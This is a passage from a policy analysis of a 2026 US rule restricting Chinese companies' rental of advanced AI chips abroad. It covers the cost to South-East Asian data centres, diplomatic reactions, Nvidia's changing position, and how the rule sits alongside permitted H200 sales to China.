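### The cost to business

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. The same summary reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks paused related loans.

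That figure doesn't measure American losses, because much of the business belongs to Asian providers and a delayed contract may still go ahead with a licence. Nvidia can also sell the chips to other buyers if demand is high enough. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chips are so scarce that every one exported to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. A Malaysian company would have more trouble finding another use for a half-finished building.

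The extra rental revenue that RAND cites goes to the US only if the provider is American. When Datasection, a Japanese company, rents chips to Tencent, Nvidia earns money from the sale of the chips, but Datasection collects the rent. American cloud companies may even gain from the new rule because they are exempt in the five named countries.

Malaysia has the most to lose among the countries with published figures. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. A property consultant in Johor told him that investors had become more selective but hadn't left. But an unnamed former project manager in Shanghai said that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen".

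The rule isn't the only reason financing for Malaysian data centres has stalled. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned centres had already stalled by 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, when investors were worried about the smuggling investigation and expected new controls.

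### Reactions in Asia

China objected immediately. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the US persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that the warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

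The US has reason to take the threat seriously. When BIS's Affiliates Rule restricted the subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China limited exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Tan says American tariffs also contributed to that decision. Both governments later suspended their measures. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs, so a dispute about cloud computing could be expensive even for companies that don't rent chips.

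Singapore and Malaysia were much more conciliatory. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia told its data centres to comply.

Both governments have cooperated publicly so far, though they may resent the rule. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, explains that part of the region's appeal was its willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. But Malaysia would find it costly to refuse to cooperate. The US was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China.

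Nvidia's tone has changed over the year. In April, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By November, Huang had resigned and the company had set up a board committee on national security policy and export controls. The committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, seemed to accept the situation more than agree with it when he said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

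### Selling H200s while restricting rentals

In autumn 2026, the US was allowing Nvidia to sell H200s to Alibaba and ByteDance in China while preparing to restrict what the same companies could rent in Japan. This looks backwards if rentals are easier to control than sales.

The permitted sales could also have been very large. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the January policy let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States, which could have meant 2 million chips, about twice ChinaTalk's central estimate for all Chinese rentals. Actual deliveries were much smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each.

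The rules are less contradictory than they look. Selling even one H200 to China requires a licence, while a Japanese provider can rent up to 759 of them to a Chinese company without a licence. Above that number, BIS considers applications for both sales and rentals case by case.

Defenders of the policy can also point to the age of the chips. The administration reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best available, whereas Tencent and ByteDance were renting or planning to rent Blackwells, which Nvidia can't sell to China at all. In a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP welcoming the November rule, John Moolenaar said that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale". On this view, the rule stops companies from renting chips they can't buy. But its threshold applies to older chips too, so it also restricts large rentals of the H200s that China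 is allowed to buy.

The conditions on H200 sales are a weaker defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these conditions as difficult to audit once the chips are in China. American officials could much more easily inspect the same chips in Osaka.

Another reply, which Tan makes, is that if Chinese companies can't rent better chips, they should want licensed H200s more, so the US could ask for more in return. But Tan also notes that Beijing's response to the H200 offer was lukewarm. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that Chinese companies want them more than their government does, and the US has to negotiate with the government.

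Some critics think the H200 policy was never mainly about security. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, describes an earlier agreement under which Nvidia and AMD could sell weaker chips to China if they gave the US Treasury 15% of the revenue, and she sees such deals as displacing technology policy. The H200 arrangement similarly included a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve the sales faster. A wish for revenue would explain the different treatment of sold and rented chips better than any theory of control does, since the US government collects nothing comparable when a Japanese company rents chips to Tencent.

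For now, the contradiction has little practical effect. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It didn't explain why, and the licensing policy remains in place.

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a more consistent approach to sales. The US has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, and they would limit exports to keep that ratio at about 8 or 9 to 1. Moolenaar wants exports to stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

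The ratio of US to Chinese computing power is usually based on the chips in each country, so it can miss rentals. Suppose the US had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and China had 2 million, a ratio of 10 to 1. If Chinese companies also rented 1 million of the chips in the US, they would be using 3 million and everyone else using chips in the US would have 19 million, a ratio of about 6 to 1.
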